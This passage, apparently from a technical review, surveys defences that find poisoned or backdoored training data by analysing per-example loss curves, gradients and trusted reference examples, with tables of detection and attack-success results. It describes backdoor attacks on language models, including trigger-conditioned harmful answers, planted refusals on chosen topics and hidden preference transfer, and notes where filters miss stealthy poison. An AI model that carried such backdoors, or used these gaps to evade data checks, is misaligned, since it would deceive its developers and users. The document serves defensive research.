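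Once the poisoning rate falls below 1%, a growing share of SEEP's seeds must be clean. At a rate of 20%, SST-2 has twenty poisoned texts for every seed, and at 1% it has one. At 0.1%, there would be about 67 poisoned texts and 673 seeds, so at least 90% of the seeds that start the search would be clean.

Such low rates are realistic in large datasets, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues found this again when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. A seed set fixed at 1% includes more clean texts as the dataset grows.

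He and colleagues chose the seed share, the number of neighbours and the density threshold in preliminary tests with BadNet on SST-2. The examples with the top 5% of scores were typically poisoned, so the team used only the top 1% as seeds, to be cautious. Most of the other results therefore come from settings not tuned to them, which makes the low miss rates more convincing. But the same settings flagged 8% to 23% of the clean items in AG News. He and colleagues point out that poisoned items in that dataset lie further apart, so the search has to cross more space to reach them. A density threshold of 10⁻⁸ may also be stricter in some datasets' representations than in others, and a defender without known poisoned examples has no obvious way to adjust it.

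### One pass and free-form answers

He and colleagues also trained two larger language models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, as classifiers. After SEEP, synonym-swap attacks on SST-2 succeeded 18.3% and 16.8% of the time, down from about 98%. On QNLI, they succeeded 7.7% and 8.5% of the time. Model size alone therefore doesn't stop SEEP from working, but these models chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas developers train most large language models to write answers, sometimes in a single pass over the data.

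If training makes one pass and records one reading per example, variability is zero and a forgetting event is impossible. The readings are also hard to compare, because the model saw some examples at the start of training and others at the end. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes Llama2-7B for one round but avoids the problem because its filter uses a separate reference model instead of a training log.

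A defender could still track how the model's predictions on each example change over time by saving, say, ten versions of the model during the pass and running the whole dataset through each. This might have an advantage over ordinary epochs, because each saved version has not yet trained on part of the data and so cannot have memorised those examples. If the loss suddenly dropped on a group of unseen examples, the model might have learned their trigger from examples it had already trained on.

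Free-form answers pose another problem, because averaging the loss can hide a short poisoned passage. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability p, and the usual loss is the average of −log p over the answer. Suppose an ordinary answer of 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.5, and an attacker appends a 12-token advertisement that the model has learned perfectly. The average falls only to 1.34, and two ordinary answers could easily differ by more. Recording each token's loss would preserve the signal, since the advertisement would appear as 12 consecutive values near zero.

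The average loss that a fixed language model assigns to an answer can reveal little about whether the answer is poisoned. Studies usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss, and treat high values as suspicious. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers planted by an attacker had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for benign ones, so a filter for high values would mostly remove clean data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which compared 100 poisoned and 100 clean reasoning texts, a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned texts also flagged 18% of the clean ones.

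### Loss filters on instruction data

Very few researchers have tested whether per-example loss during fine-tuning can find poisoned instruction data, the pairs of requests and answers that teach a language model to follow instructions. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an early test. The attack used 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. They made up about 2% of a training set drawn from ten tasks and taught a 3-billion-parameter model to treat the name as a sign of a positive text.

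The filter removed the examples with the highest loss, the opposite of SEEP's choice. After two epochs, the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss contained half of the poisoned examples. Removing this data and retraining lowered the rate at which the model misclassified negative texts about James Bond from 92.8% to 35.2%, and validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

The filter worked much better with losses from before any fine-tuning than with losses from the sixth epoch. To catch half of the poison, it had to remove 22.4% of the data with the earlier losses and 53.2% with the later ones, which is slightly worse than random removal. Removing low-loss examples at the sixth epoch would not have worked well either, because the typical poisoned example ranked near the middle.

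The model learned this poison late. After two epochs, the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time, although validation accuracy was already within 4.5% of its value after ten epochs. The low poisoning rate and the spread of the poison over five tasks may explain the contrast with SEEP's insertion attacks, where thousands of texts in a single task shared a trigger.

Some poisoned answers may never have a high loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that trains a model to refuse requests about a chosen topic or from a chosen group of people, and reports that the poisoned examples were hard to remove by filtering the data. It explains that the attack is hard to detect because a safety-trained model can already refuse requests, so training it to refuse a few more takes only a small change. This suggests that the poisoned answers probably wouldn't have unusually high loss,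 so a high-loss filter would also have difficulty finding them.

### Forgetting a free-form answer

A language model's answer can be partly right, so a forgetting event needs a new definition. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measures how many words the model's answer shares with the training answer and defines forgetting as the drop in that overlap during a second stage of training. Its method, ForgetFilter, fine-tunes a safety-trained model on the suspect data and then on safe examples for 1,000 steps. It discards every suspect example whose overlap score fell by more than 0.1 and trains the original model again on the rest. The method resembles second-split forgetting, except that the second stage uses only trusted data.

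LLaMA-7B forgot biased, toxic and harmful answers faster than useful ones. The table shows the F1 score for finding these three kinds of answers. The last row gives the score a filter would get by flagging everything.

| Type of unsafe answer | 25% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 75% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 82.3% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Toxic | 81.2% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| Harmful | 68.7% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
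| Flagging everything | 40.0% | 66.7% | 85.7% |

The scores rise with the share of unsafe data, partly because a high F1 becomes easier to achieve. The method improves most on flagging every example when 25% of the data is unsafe. At 75%, it does worse than that baseline on harmful answers and hardly better on toxic ones.

ForgetFilter also needs safe examples that cover the same type of safety problem as the unsafe data. When the second stage covered a different type, the model forgot unsafe and useful answers at about the same pace. The smallest model tested, a version of GPT-2 with 334 million parameters, showed no difference even with matching examples. None of the unsafe data carried a trigger. A backdoor would probably be harder to find this way, because training on safe examples without the trigger would do little to change the model's response when the trigger is present.

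### Newer filters that leave out the training log

Recent filters for language models mostly use other evidence. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute one gradient per example before fine-tuning begins. The gradient is the parameter change that the example calls for, here in the layer that turns the model's internal representation into token probabilities. They measure how evenly this change spreads over its 16 strongest directions:

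H = −(1/log 16) Σ qⱼ log qⱼ

where qⱼ is direction j's share of the total strength. H is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when all are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to have higher values, and the method sets its cut-off at the low point between the two groups.

On four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example and cut attack success in Llama-2-7B to zero, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. On WebQA, however, only a little over half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. An earlier gradient filter, GraCeFul, from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on WebQA, but attack success after retraining was zero there too. All the attacks appended the same invitation to click a malicious link, so the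 gradients may reflect that odd ending more than the trigger. Attacks that produce ordinary-looking answers would be a harder test.

*PoTS* (2025) follows training over time but checks whole updates. An auditor compares each step with the previous saved version of the model. In most of the models tested, the auditor can detect poison once it makes up about 10% of a step's examples. This can show when poisoning happened, but not which examples were responsible.

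Some poisons may leave too little evidence in any single example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to general requests. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, but models trained on the rest still favoured the target. Eleven defences applied to the data, none of which used training losses, failed to stop the attack. Even a classifier trained on known poison was only about 30% accurate at sorting held-out answers into five groups (clean and four targets), compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the tests used a fully poisoned dataset, so a log of its losses would include no clean examples for comparison.

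## What does comparing the whole loss curve with trusted examples add?

If the defender already knows that some training examples are clean, their loss curves show what an ordinary curve looks like for this dataset and network. The defender can then compare the other examples with them across every epoch, instead of using a single reading or a total, and doesn't have to guess in advance whether the network learns the poison faster or more slowly than clean data.

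### Matching curves to known groups

The idea comes from research on messy datasets rather than attacks. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts training images by comparing their loss curves with those of small groups of images whose type is known. Each group is called a probe and contains 250 images. One probe holds typical images of their class and another holds atypical ones. The rest hold images with random labels, images with added noise, pure noise with random labels, and images from outside the dataset. A program can build the probes without human annotation.

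The probes stay in the training set because the loss curves of images the network doesn't train on can diverge from those of images it does. For each remaining image, the method finds the 20 probe curves closest to that image's curve and counts how many come from each group. If 14 of the 20 come from the random-label group, the method assigns the image a 70% probability of having a random label.

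Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, using additional images whose group they knew. With the four groups whose curves differ most, the method chose the right group about 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 78% with all six groups, because the curves of randomly labelled images overlap with those of images from outside the dataset.

The curves also helped correct wrong labels during training. At the highest noise levels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 59%, compared with 47% for an earlier method designed only for label noise. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 16.5% and 6.5%. Correction worked almost as well after 10 epochs of ordinary training as after 105.

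The method depends on different kinds of examples having different loss curves, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a strong assumption. It also needs a probe for every kind of example it is meant to find, and a defender who has never seen the attacker's trigger cannot build one for backdoors.

### Distance from the clean curves

BaDLoss, the defence by Alex and colleagues outlined at the start, removes the need for a backdoor probe. Two of its designers had worked on *Metadata Archaeology*. BaDLoss keeps only a clean probe and treats examples as suspicious if their loss curves are far from the clean ones. It compares each example's curve with the 50 nearest of 250 trusted curves, discards the 40% of examples that are farthest away, and retrains the model on the rest.

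The logged run lasts 30% of the epochs planned for the final model. Training on several attacks at once makes the loss jump, so BaDLoss skips any epoch whose average training loss is more than twice the average over the last three epochs kept. On CIFAR-10, the loss spiked in epochs 2 and 21. Distances use squared differences, so one bad epoch can outweigh many ordinary ones. For example, a jump of 3 in a single epoch counts as much as a gap of 0.55 in each of 30 epochs.

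If sᵢ is the loss curve of example i and N(i) is the set of its k nearest trusted curves, the score is

score(i) = (1/k) Σ_{g ∈ N(i)} ‖sᵢ − g‖

‖sᵢ − g‖ = √[ Σₑ (sᵢₑ − gₑ)² ]

where e runs over the recorded epochs. The pseudocode uses this plain average. The formula in the published paper instead adds up ln(‖sᵢ − g‖ + 10⁻⁸), which can rank examples differently because it gives more weight to very close neighbours.

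A small invented case shows how the score works. Suppose the log covers five epochs and there are three trusted examples, with these losses:

- A: 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3
- B: 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5
- C: 1.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2

The table scores four other examples by their average distance to the two nearest trusted curves.

| Example | Loss, epochs 1–5 | Average loss | Two nearest curves | Score |
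|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9, 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.02 | A (0.22), B (0.28) | 0.25 |
| Falls too fast | 0.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.14 | C (1.35), A (1.91) | 1.63 |
| Falls too slowly | 2.6, 2.4, 2.1, 1.8, 1.4 | 2.06 | B (2.10), A (2.58) | 2.34 |
| Starts high, ends low | 2.8, 2.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.10 | B (1.29), A (1.39) | 1.34 |

The fast and slow examples both score far above the ordinary one. A filter for low loss would catch only the fast example, and a filter for high loss would catch only the slow one. The last example has an average loss between those of A (0.92) and B (1.14), so averaging over the run would not reveal it, but its score is five times that of the ordinary example.

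However, the score can rise higher for slowly learned examples than for quickly learned ones. Loss cannot fall below zero, so if an example's loss stays under a trusted curve, its distance from that curve is at most the curve's distance from zero, which is 1.85 for curve C. A slowly learned example has no such limit. A quickly learned example is also compared with the trusted examples most like it, which are the easiest ones. The highest-ranked examples are therefore likely to be mostly those the network finds hard, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

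### Several attacks at once

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss for datasets poisoned by several attackers, or by one attacker using several methods to raise the odds of success. They planted up to seven backdoors at once. Five use the patch, single pixel, random noise, frequency pattern and Narcissus triggers from the earlier loss curves. Of the other two, one blends a fixed pattern over the whole picture and the other blends stripes. The stripe and Narcissus attacks are clean-label. The combined poison lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the three smaller datasets, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attacks.

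One trigger can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch attack trained the network to attend to the corner where the pixel also appears.

The table gives attack success before and after BaDLoss. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. A dash means the attack was not tested.

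| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data poisoned | about 8% | about 10% | about 9% | 0.28% |
| Patch | 91.6% → 1.7% | 93.2% → 0.1% | 49.7% → 35.6% | 91.2% → 2.5% |
| Single pixel | 35.0% → 0.9% | 93.1% → 0.0% | – | – |
| Random noise | 99.3% → 6.2% | 99.7% → 10.3% | 71.2% → 1.7% | 99.1% → 29.5% |
| Fixed pattern | 96.7% → 4.3% | 100% → 0.2% | 95.5% → 3.8% | 92.5% → 0.1% |
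| Stripes | 45.4% → 33.5% | 49.4% → 1.8% | 56.5% → 53.2% | 68.1% → 46.0% |
| Narcissus | 99.9% → 7.8% | – | – | – |
| Frequency | 100% → 1.4% | 100% → 49.3% | 91.2% → 1.6% | 92.0% → 0.1% |
| Average attack success | 81.1% → 8.0% | 89.2% → 10.3% | 72.8% → 19.2% | 88.6% → 15.6% |
| Clean accuracy | 91.8% → 88.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% | 90.9% → 85.6% | 58.0% → 54.5% |

BaDLoss reduced every attack on every dataset, but some reductions were small. It worked least well against the stripes, perhaps partly because the test overstates their success. Alex and colleagues double the strength of all blended triggers at test time, and stripes that strong could cause some errors even in a model trained without poison. They report no rate for such a model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

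Of the eight other defences, only Causal Backdoor Defense came close on attack success, with averages of 15.1% on CIFAR-10 and 9.7% on GTSRB. It trains a weak model to learn the backdoor and a second model to differ from the first. But clean accuracy fell to about 71% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on GTSRB. For Frequency Analysis on CIFAR-10, the published paper replaces the draft's clean accuracy of 9.8% with 91.0% and gives an average attack success of 75.3%.

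On ImageNet, the stripes made up only 0.01% of the data, or about 120 images, and all the attacks together made up about 3,400. BaDLoss discarded about 480,000 images to remove most of them. Even if it had caught every poisoned image, its precision would have been only 0.7%.

### One attack at a time

A single attack should be easier to remove, since the defender still discards 40% of the data but the data contains much less poison. This was true on average for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but BaDLoss did far worse on GTSRB.

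| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.9% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 71.8% → 29.2% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% → 0.9% | 1.0% → 0.0% | – |
| Random noise | 100% → 1.7% | 98.5% → 67.3% | 72.7% → 3.7% |
| Fixed pattern | 99.9% → 3.1% | 100% → 34.0% | 94.9% → 1.0% |
| Stripes | 18.9% → 19.9% | 57.0% → 60.7% | 79.4% → 30.6% |
| Narcissus | 75.6% → 0.7% | – | – |
| Frequency | 100% → 0.8% | 99.7% → 33.8% | 51.5% → 0.8% |
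| Average attack success | 79.2% → 4.0% | 74.4% → 32.7% | 74.0% → 13.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.9% → 85.1% | 97.6% → 94.7% | 91.0% → 86.2% |

Four of the six GTSRB attacks still succeeded at least a third of the time after filtering. The random-noise attack succeeded 67.3% of the time when it was the only attack, compared with 10.3% when five others were present. What else the network is learning probably affects how fast it learns the noise, and the poisoned curves may have been closer to the clean ones in the single-attack run. The difference could also be due to chance, since the tables give one value per setting and no measure of spread.

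Neural Cleanse did clearly better than BaDLoss on GTSRB, although Alex and colleagues describe BaDLoss as comparable to other defences there. Neural Cleanse reduced average attack success to 9.7%, with a clean accuracy of 96.9%. When all the attacks were present, it changed nothing, and average attack success stayed at 89.2%. This is because it looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, and attacked classes no longer look unusual when there are several of them.

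### What the cut-off reveals about the ranking

About 8% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, so a perfect ranking would let the defender remove all the poison by discarding that 8%. (The rates listed for the individual attacks add up to only 6%, but the paper elsewhere mentions a highest rate of 3%, which would account for the rest.) The next table shows the results at different cut-offs when all the attacks were present.

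| Share discarded | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | GTSRB, clean accuracy | GTSRB, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.6% | 82.2% | 97.6% | 76.4% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 82.2% | 96.8% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 60.2% | 97.6% | 35.9% |
| 30% | 89.9% | 33.3% | 96.1% | 24.5% |
| 40% | 88.4% | 11.4% | 94.8% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 85.8% | 6.4% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 81.7% | 7.3% | 89.5% | 0.9% |
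| 70% | 80.3% | 5.8% | 88.0% | 1.3% |

Discarding the 5,000 most suspicious CIFAR-10 images did not change the average attack success rate, which was 81.1% without a filter. Many of those images must have been clean. Some may have been poisoned, but enough poisoned images ranked as less suspicious to keep nearly every attack working.

Still, the ranking is much better than chance, because discarding 40% of the images at random would leave the poisoning rate unchanged. BaDLoss ranks most poisoned images above the typical clean image but below many unusual clean ones, as we would expect if hard clean images, whose loss can be very high, rank highest.

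The order in which the attacks fail fits this explanation. The single-pixel attack, which the network learns more slowly than clean data, succeeded only 2.6% of the time when BaDLoss discarded 20% of the images. The patch attack, whose loss curve runs close to the clean ones, succeeded 86.4% of the time when 20% were discarded and 41.3% when 30% were. The random noise attack still succeeded 29.7% of the time when 40% were discarded.

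A 40% cut-off discards 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. At most about 4,000 of them can be poisoned, so precision is no higher than 20% and the false positive rate is at least 35%. Alex and colleagues measured detection directly on GTSRB, where BaDLoss discarded 95.1% of the poisoned images. With 10% of the data poisoned, that implies a precision of about 24% and a false positive rate of about 34%. Rare classes lost a larger share of their images than common ones.

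The large cut-off also makes it harder to compare BaDLoss with other filters. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual internal representations, discards only 15% of the data, as did the versions of Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation in these tests. On CIFAR-10, average attack success was 46.4% after Spectral Signatures, 63.9% after Anti-Backdoor Learning and 67.2% after Cognitive Distillation. With BaDLoss it was 82.2% when 10% of the data was discarded and 60.2% when 20% was, so at an equal cut-off BaDLoss would probably have done worse than Spectral Signatures. On GTSRB, the other three filters all left average attack success above 80%, while BaDLoss reduced it to 48.2% by discarding only 10%. Comparing whole loss curves therefore worked clearly better on GTSRB, but much of its benefit on CIFAR-10 came from discarding more data.

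Alex and colleagues chose the 40% based on attack success on CIFAR-10, then used it on the other datasets without further tuning. A real defender cannot measure the success of an unknown trigger, so Alex and colleagues suggest deciding how much loss of clean accuracy is acceptable and discarding as many examples as that allows.

### Two values for one setting, and six networks

The paper reports two different averages for attack success on CIFAR-10 at the 40% cut-off, 7.98% in the main results and abstract and 11.35% in the cut-off table. Clean accuracy and the rates for five of the seven attacks are identical. Almost all of the difference comes from the random noise attack, which succeeds 6.16% of the time in the main results and 29.69% in the cut-off table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both averages are far below the 81.1% without a filter, but only the 11.35% comes from the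 same set of results as the other cut-offs.

Random noise is also the attack whose result changes most from one network to another.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Success of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| DenseNet | 81.4% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 11.4% | 29.7% |
| VGG-16 | 82.8% | 13.8% | 33.6% |
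| ResNet-34 | 85.4% | 16.5% | 77.5% |

ResNet-34 did worse than both the smaller and the larger ResNet, so network size doesn't explain the pattern. The random-noise images are harder to learn than clean data only at low poisoning rates, and a likelier explanation is that 1% is close to the rate at which this reverses. A small change in learning speed could then decide whether the filter catches the poison. Alex and colleagues warn that results can also vary a lot between runs of the same network.

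The defender can produce the log with a different network from the one they finally train. Alex and colleagues propose using a network that takes less compute to train, which would allow more epochs, and using larger batches to make the curves steadier. They test neither idea.

### Storage, computing time and small datasets

The loss curves take little space to store. On ImageNet, recording the loss of 1.2 million images over 15 epochs produces 18 million numbers, or 72 megabytes at four bytes each. Comparing every curve with 250 trusted ones takes little compute compared with training.

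Alex and colleagues count a pass without updates as a third of an ordinary epoch. On CIFAR-10, the 30 logged epochs and their extra passes take as much compute as 40 ordinary epochs. The final run of 100 epochs uses only 60% of the data, so it adds the equivalent of about 60. The total of about 100 is close to the compute needed to train once on the full dataset. Neural Cleanse needs the equivalent of about 20 epochs per class, or 200 on CIFAR-10 and 860 on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

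Alex and colleagues expect BaDLoss to be computationally feasible even for LAION-5B, a collection of billions of image-text pairs. But models such as CLIP learn from such pairs by contrastive learning, without class labels. In the draft, they warned that BaDLoss would probably work much worse in this kind of training, because other researchers had found that clean and poisoned examples behave more alike there.

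Imagenette, a small dataset, was the only one on which BaDLoss failed to stop the patch. Alex and colleagues suspect that small datasets make individual loss curves noisier.

A rough calculation shows that noise can make a clean example rank as more suspicious than a poisoned one. Suppose the log covers 75 epochs, as it does on Imagenette, and each reading of an ordinary clean example contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two such examples will be about √(75 × (0.04 + 0.04)) = 2.4 apart, even if their underlying curves are the same. A poisoned example with the same noise and a steady gap of 0.3 will be about 3.6 from an ordinary clean one. But a clean example with twice the noise and no gap will be farther away, at about 3.9.

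### How clean the trusted examples must be

BaDLoss assumes its 250 reference examples are clean, but human inspection may not guarantee this. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had been slightly altered but kept their labels. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned this way, a random sample of 250 contains two or three poisoned images on average, and the annotators would probably miss about two of them.

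The same study found that five defences based on trusted examples failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image in a hundred made one of them worse than random selection. Other methods tolerate more poisoning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution (2026)* describes a detector whose AUC against a blended trigger fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of its trusted set carried the same trigger, and to 0.931 when 5% did. A different trigger in 1% of the trusted set made no difference.

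BaDLoss should tolerate some poisoned examples in the trusted set fairly well if it uses the plain average. Suppose a poisoned example is at a distance of 2 from its clean neighbours, and 12 of the 250 trusted examples carry the same trigger and are only 0.1 away. Those 12 would be among its 50 nearest neighbours and lower its score from 2 to 1.54. With the logarithm in the published formula, they would lower it to the equivalent of 0.97, so the choice of formula could matter a good deal when the trusted set isn't clean.

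How the trusted examples are spread over the classes may matter too. Han and colleagues found that this mattered more than the number of clean examples for their own method, which compares images by similarity and doesn't use a training log. BaDLoss can compare losses between classes, so it can run without trusted examples of every class. It had to do this on ImageNet, where 250 trusted examples could cover at most a quarter of the 1,000 classes. Alex and colleagues suggest including a fixed number from each class where possible.

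Han and colleagues also use the poisoned examples that inspection confirms, and found that even a handful helped substantially. On CIFAR-10, against three clean-label attacks without triggers, their method caught at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data. A defender could also use confirmed poisons as a *Metadata Archaeology* probe, which would supply the missing backdoor group.

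### Trusted examples without the curves

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted examples far more precisely and ignores the order in which examples are learned. It trains a classifier on the suspect data and takes the classifier's internal representation of each image. It then finds the mixture of trusted images from the same class that best reproduces this representation, and subtracts it. This should remove most of the ordinary variation within the class. If the remainders for many images in one class point in the same direction, the method treats that direction as a sign of a trigger and flags the images that lie far along it.

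With 30 trusted images per class, SCR detected an average of over 99.5% of the poisoned images on each of three datasets, with an average false positive rate below 2%. The tests covered up to twelve attacks, including clean-label and source-specific ones, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. After retraining, average attack success was below 1%, and clean accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what a perfect filter would have achieved. BaDLoss protects less reliably than SCR and flags over a third of the clean images.

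SCR needs 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, because Tiny-ImageNet has more classes. It also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, and Yang and colleagues restrict their threat model to that case. SCR looks for poison only in classes whose shared shift is much larger than the median across all classes. In the seven-attack test on CIFAR-10, up to seven of the ten classes could be targets, so the median class might itself be poisoned. The same weakness made Neural Cleanse ineffective in that test.

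## Can loss curves expose poisons without any trusted examples?

BaDLoss and SCR need a few hundred examples known to be clean. A company that buys labelled data from anonymous contributors may have none, and then it can only compare the suspect examples with one another. Gao and colleagues built the Telltale filter for this situation. It looks for a group of examples whose losses late in training behave differently from the rest.

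### How Telltale turns curves into clusters

The simplest approach would be to group examples by their raw loss curves. Gao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a white-square trigger on 1% of the images, and the poisoned curves lay scattered among the clean ones. Telltale therefore processes the curves before grouping them:

1. Cut off the early epochs. Train normally and watch the average loss on held-out validation data. Once it has barely changed for several epochs, treat the model as converged, train for a set number of further epochs, and keep only the losses from this last part.
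2. Compress each curve. Train an LSTM, the type of network in Jia and colleagues' detector, to encode each curve as a list of numbers from which a second network can rebuild it. Keep the lists and discard the second network.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites each list as a sum of waves.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points lying close together and leaves isolated points out.

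The first step discards most of the loss log. In a 120-epoch run with the patch trigger, Telltale kept the losses from epoch 93 onwards, or 28 values per image. In the 400-epoch Narcissus run, it kept only the losses from the last 23 epochs.

### Three curves with the same average

A small invented example shows what a Fourier transform can reveal. The transform of a list x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1} is

X_k = Σₜ xₜ e^(−2πikt/N)

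where k is the number of cycles a wave completes over the whole list. The size of X_k is the wave's amplitude, or strength. The angle of X_k is its phase, which gives the point in the cycle at which the wave starts.

| Curve | Loss over eight epochs | Average | Amplitude, two cycles | Amplitude, four cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .1 .3 .1 .3 .1 .3 .1 .3 | .2 | 0 | .80 |
| B | .1 .1 .3 .3 .1 .1 .3 .3 | .2 | .57 | 0 |
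| C | .3 .1 .3 .1 .3 .1 .3 .1 | .2 | 0 | .80 |

All three curves have the same average and standard deviation, so neither statistic can distinguish them. An epoch-by-epoch comparison puts A closer to B (a distance of 0.40) than to C (0.57), even though C is just A shifted by one epoch. The shift changes only the phases, so A and C have identical amplitudes.

The transform adds no information, but it changes the groups because Telltale stores the amplitude and phase of each X_k separately. If Telltale stored each X_k as an ordinary complex number, the distance between any two lists would grow by the same factor, √N, and the groups would stay the same. In Gao and colleagues' test, amplitude alone separated most of the poisoned images from the clean ones, phase alone did worse, and the two together separated nearly all of them.

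However, Telltale applies the transform to the encoder's output, not to the losses. The numbers in that output may not follow the order of the epochs, so a wave with two cycles does not necessarily correspond to a loss that rises and falls twice. The encoder may also rearrange the curves more than it shortens them. The only output length the paper gives is 30 numbers, and many of the truncated curves have fewer readings than that.

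### Clustering without knowing the number of groups

DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, which Gao and colleagues set to 5 and 4. A point with at least four points within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, along with their other neighbours, and all remaining points are outliers.

DBSCAN suits a defender who doesn't know whether the dataset contains poison, because it can return a single cluster. K-means, another common method, requires the number of clusters beforehand. When Gao and colleagues set that number to two, K-means caught 97.1% of the poison in a poisoned dataset but flagged about half of a clean one.

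The paper describes poisoned examples both as a dense cluster and as outliers. A filter that flagged everything outside the largest cluster would cover both cases, as long as most of the data is clean.

### Detection across images, sound, text and ages

Every model that learns by lowering a loss produces a loss curve, so Telltale does not depend on the type of data. It can also handle regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Gao and colleagues tested this with a network that estimates age from photographs. They added a white square to 1% of the training photographs and changed the age recorded for each of these to 50.

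| Data | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended image | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Warped image (WaNet) | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Invisible pattern for each image (ISSBA) | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific patch | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
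| GTSRB | Source-specific | – | 99.15% | 0.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 1% | 98.42% | 0.07% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended image | 1% | 99.75% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet | Source-specific | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Speech commands | Cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | Noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Misspelled last word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions (TREC) | "Do" as first word | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
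| Ages from photographs | White square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

These rates are far better than BaDLoss achieved with 250 trusted examples, and they depend little on how much of the data is poisoned. With VGG16, Telltale caught 98.3% of patch-poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.5% at 5%, whereas filters that select low-loss examples tend to fail at low poisoning rates. Changing the network also made little difference, with ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152 all giving detection rates of at least 98.8%. When the defender adapted a network using only 5,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, Telltale caught 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.5% of the clean ones.

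Precision can still be low when the attacker needs only a few poisoned examples. In the Narcissus test, the method detected 24 of 25 poisoned images (96%) but also flagged about 305 clean ones (a false positive rate of 0.61%), so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned. Removing 305 clean images from CIFAR-10 would hardly affect the final model, but someone trying to identify a malicious contributor would have to sort through them.

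Results on source-specific backdoors show that Telltale does more than find triggers. The CIFAR-10 test included about 1,000 correctly labelled cover images. If the researchers counted these as clean, the false positive rate implies that Telltale wrongly flagged about 150 images in total, so it would have left at least 850 cover images in the dataset. Those should do no harm, since they teach the model to ignore the trigger.

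Gao and colleagues don't report how often the attacks succeed after retraining on the filtered data, but the number of missed images gives some indication. Telltale missed 67 of the 2,500 warped images. The backdoored model did not assign 40 of those 67 to the attacker's class, so those 40 may have contributed little to the backdoor. The researchers also found that WaNet was not very effective at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 500 images, so 67 are probably too few to plant the backdoor.

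### Results outside the stated limits

According to the abstract, Telltale detected at least 95.52% of the poison and flagged at most 0.61% of the clean examples in every evaluation. Three results in the table fall outside these limits. The detection rate was 94.65% on AudioMNIST and 95.44% on TREC, and the false positive rate was 0.75% on ImageNet. Telltale also flagged more than 0.61% of clean examples on unpoisoned data and against a poison designed to evade detection.

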